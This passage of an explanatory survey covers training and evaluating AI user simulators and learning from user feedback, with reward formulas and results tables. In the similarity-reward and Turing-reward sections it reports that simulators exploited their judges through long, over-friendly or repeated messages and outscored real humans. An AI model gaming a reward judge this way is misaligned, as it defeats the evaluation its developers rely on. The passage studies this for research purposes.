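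Whether the user keeps talking is a worse proxy for the user's good. The label marks the last reply of every conversation as a failure, even when the user leaves because they have what they came for. If an assistant gives the laptop advice in one message and the user leaves to unplug the machine, that reply counts as unengaging, but if the assistant had spread the same advice over five messages, the first four would have counted as engaging. Conversation length also depends on things other than the replies. For example, adding one second of delay shortened Chai's conversations by 3%.

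On an entertainment app, a long chat is more likely to be a good one. But people can keep talking because something annoyed them or because they find it hard to stop. Irvine and colleagues measured how much people used the app, not whether they were better off for it. Other evidence suggests caution. Pang and colleagues' judges saw no improvement from the "any answer" signal, which is the same as Chai's label with $K = 1$. When Jaques and colleagues compared possible rewards with users' upvotes in 2020, upvoted replies did not come with longer conversations.

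### Complaints and corrections

People who use an assistant usually have a task, so they often say in their next message what was wrong with the last reply. The WildReward model, for example, learned from follow-up messages in WildChat. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that needs no separate reward model. In one example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and complains that they wanted only yes or no.

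The method compares how likely the assistant's model finds each token of its original reply with and without the complaint $o$:

$$\log \pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i}) - \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}),$$

where $y_{<i}$ stands for the reply's earlier tokens. If the complaint makes a token less likely, training discourages that token. The unwanted explanation after "YES" becomes less likely, so the model learns which part of the reply to drop. A single score for the whole reply would not show this.

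This works only if the model treats the complaint as an instruction for a second attempt. A pure reply predictor could instead treat it as evidence of what the first attempt was like. Since people complain about length after getting long answers, the complaint would then make a long answer more likely and reverse the signal.

Evidence on how much such feedback helps is mixed. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied WildChat and another public log of conversations with assistants. Training on what users said in their feedback, rather than only on whether it was positive or negative, helped on MTBench, a set of short questions written by people, but not on the longer and more complex questions in WildBench.

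Another problem is that many users say nothing about a reply. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) recorded the mouse movements of 59 crowd workers as they read replies to 1,336 questions, and used webcams to estimate where they looked. Adding these signals raised a reward model's accuracy in predicting preferences from 55% to 64%. Existing conversation logs contain neither signal, and many people would object to an assistant that tracks their eyes.

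### Simulating the user

A model that predicts $p(u \mid x, y)$ is also a user simulator, since it can write what the user might say next. Developers use simulators to test and train assistants without recruiting people for every conversation. For a simulator, imitating the user is the goal rather than a proxy for it. If a real user would be vague, rude or wrong, the simulator should be too, and the laptop log's bland replies would be correct. A measure of how well the model imitates can still be a poor proxy for that goal.

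User simulators are usually assistant models instructed to play a user. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, argue that this is the wrong kind of model. They used five collections of conversations to compare open models before and after training to follow instructions.

One of their tests follows from the cross-entropy formula. A model's average loss on human messages is $H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$, where $q$ is the human distribution and $p$ is the model's. Its average loss on its own messages is $H(p)$. The two losses are equal if the model matches people exactly, though they can also be equal by coincidence. They were close for the original models. The instruction-trained versions had very low loss on their own messages and much higher loss on human messages.

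The original models had a different weakness. Their messages sometimes strayed from the subject or from what the user wanted. Kang and colleagues had the original model write several candidate messages, then had the instruction-trained version choose one without rewriting it. This combination gave the best overall accuracy and diversity.

### Similarity rewards and log-probability

Gandhi and colleagues compared ways to train a simulator. In one, a language model scored how closely a generated message matched the real one, giving up to one point for meaning and up to one for the information it contained. Another directly raised the log-probability of the real message, either by ordinary fine-tuning or by having the model reason first.

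When the model reasons, the probability of the message $y$ is an average over possible reasoning $z$, which is hard to optimise. They used a lower bound instead:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \log \mathbb{E}_z[p(y \mid x, z)] \ge \mathbb{E}_z[\log p(y \mid x, z)].$$

The gradient of the bound has two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\nabla \log p(y \mid x, z)\big] + \mathbb{E}_z\big[(\log p(y \mid x, z) - b)\,\nabla \log p(z \mid x)\big].$$

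The first term trains the model to write the real message after its reasoning. The second term favours reasoning that makes the real message more likely than a baseline $b$.

Two annotators then compared 100 messages from each model with the real ones and chose the more natural and appropriate message in each pair.

| Training | Judge's score (out of 2) | Log-probability of real message | Wins against real message |
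|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Similarity reward | about 1.4 | −4.4 | 0% |
| Similarity reward, with reasoning | about 1.8 | −10.2 | 0% |
| Fine-tuning | – | −1.72 | 47.3% |
| Log-probability, with reasoning | – | −1.24 | 49.8% |

Training on similarity raised the judge's score throughout but made the simulator much worse. The models wrote long, over-friendly messages, repeated earlier turns or offered several possible messages in parentheses. A long message is more likely to include the content of the real one. When the researchers filtered out simple tricks and added a length reward, the models learned other tricks.

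Reasoning made the model better at earning whatever reward it was trained on, including by exploiting the judge. The judge was also weak, with only 3 billion parameters. The same tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was too expensive to use in training. With only 100 conversations, the small gap between the last two rows could be chance, but the similarity reward clearly failed.

### Turing rewards

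Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, start from the fact that one person could say many different things at the same point in a conversation. They argue that a simulator should produce something the person might have said, not match the one message they happened to send. Their judge sees some of the user's earlier conversations, the real message and a simulated one. It gives a score $s$ from 1, if the real message seems more likely to be the user's, to 7, if the simulated one does. The reward is

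$$r = \frac{\min(s, 5) - 1}{6}.$$

The cap at 5 exists because early versions of the simulator learned to look more human to the judge than real people did. Unlike the discriminator in adversarial imitation, the judge is never retrained on the simulator's latest messages, so it cannot learn to detect messages that exploit it.

In the human test, 360 participants also saw the user's history and chose which of two messages the user had written. The table shows how often they chose the simulated message, with 600 choices per entry.

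| Training | Chats with assistants | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Fine-tuning, then similarity reward | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Fine-tuning, then Turing reward | 0.57 | 0.50 |

Wang and colleagues count 0.57 as the best result on chat, and its difference from the other two methods' results is statistically significant. But a perfect copy would score 0.50, because nobody could tell it from the original. The simulator overshot that target, since at 0.57 people picked the simulated message more often than the real one. The cap on the reward may be too high to prevent this, because the reward still rises from 4 to 5 even though a 4 already means that the judge can't tell the messages apart. On Reddit, the Turing reward scored exactly 0.50, and the similarity reward matched that target within the margin of error.

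The similarity reward did no harm here, unlike in Gandhi and colleagues' experiments. Wang and colleagues used a judge with 397 billion parameters, told it to penalise unsupported content, and added a penalty for messages much longer or shorter than the real one. These measures would have blocked many of the tricks that the smaller judge missed.

### The disagreement about log-probability

Wang and colleagues also tried log-probability as a reward, but they left it out of the human test because an automated judge rated its results below those of both other rewards. Gandhi and colleagues had found log-probability to be the best of their methods.

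The most likely explanation is that Wang and colleagues dropped the first term of the gradient, the one that trains the model to write the real message, because training was more stable without it. The remaining reward depends only on the reasoning, so after good reasoning the model gets the same reward whether its message is good or bad.

Their models also had less room to improve because they had all been fine-tuned on real messages, which is itself a way of maximising log-probability. On chat, the fine-tuned model scored 0.49 against real messages, close to the 47.3% that Gandhi and colleagues got from fine-tuning. Both results suggest that plain fine-tuning achieves most of the possible improvement in a simulator.

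The tests also reward different things. To give real messages a high log-probability, a model must spread its probability over everything the user might say. A judge who sees one message at a time can't tell whether the simulator always sends the same sort of message, so a simulator of a moody customer that is always polite could pass every such test and still be a bad model of the customer. Neither team had human judges compare the full log-probability method with the Turing reward, so it is unclear which would do better.

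### Staying on task

To test an assistant, a simulator also has to pursue a goal and mention everything the goal requires. Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, released UserLM-2.0, which they trained for both. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on the user's side of WildChat conversations, then applied reinforcement learning with the reward

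$$r = r_{\text{quality}} \cdot (r_{\text{coverage}} + r_{\text{naturalness}} + r_{\text{termination}}).$$

The quality term is zero if the simulator copies its instructions, repeats itself word for word or starts acting as the assistant. Coverage is the share of the task's requirements that the simulator mentions, and termination rewards it for ending the chat only after it has mentioned them all. Naturalness is scored by a discriminator that takes the task and the user's messages as input. The researchers retrained the discriminator every 25 steps on a mix of new and old conversations.

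A simulated conversation counted as valid if it met the quality standard, ended properly, covered at least 80% of the task and went undetected by at least one of three detectors.

| Source of the user's messages | Task covered | Fooled a detector | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol, told to act as a user | 79.7% | 10.2% | 6.7% |
| Best earlier simulator | 60.7% | 40.9% | 14.1% |
| UserLM-2.0, fine-tuning only | 76.0% | 68.2% | 27.8% |
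| UserLM-2.0 | 88.0% | 71.8% | 46.2% |
| Real users | 96.0% | 100% | 80.2% |

Some naturalness rewards made conversations less likely to fool a detector than using no such reward. Without one, 42.0% of conversations fooled the detector. The figure fell to 14.0% or 24.5% with a language model as the judge, depending on how it judged, and to 11.3% with a discriminator that the researchers never retrained.

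UserLM-2.0 is also easier to detect than the table suggests. When Gul and colleagues trained a separate detector for each simulator, the one for UserLM-2.0 gave the simulator's conversations an average probability of 9.4% of being real. The average was 25.3% for the version before reinforcement learning and 96.4% for real users. Reinforcement learning kept the simulator on task but introduced recognisable patterns into its conversations.

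### Errors that reach the assistant

An assistant's developer may never notice these faults in the simulator, because they look like faults or strengths of the assistant. On tasks with seven requirements, UserLM-2.0 mentioned 79% of them on average, while real users mentioned 99%. An assistant that meets every requirement the simulator mentions will still miss about a fifth of them, and a developer who checks the result against the full list will blame the assistant.

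Simulators also make requests differently from real users. Real users used a median of 34 words per requirement, compared with 59 for UserLM-2.0 and 83 for GPT-5.6-Sol. In conversations of up to six turns, real users revealed 56% of the task in their first message, while two assistant models told to act as users, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, revealed 70% to 77%. An assistant trained only with these simulators gets little practice at working out what a user has left unsaid.

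Gul and colleagues measured the simulators, not assistants trained with them, but a calculation shows how the difference could change an assistant's behaviour. Suppose an assistant's score is ten times the share of the task it knows when it answers. It can also ask a question first, which reveals the rest of the task but loses 3.5 points for taking up the user's time. Asking therefore always scores 6.5 points. Answering at once scores between 7.0 and 7.7 with the two simulated users but only 5.6 with real users. Training with the simulators would teach the assistant not to ask, so it would score 0.9 points less in each conversation with a real person.
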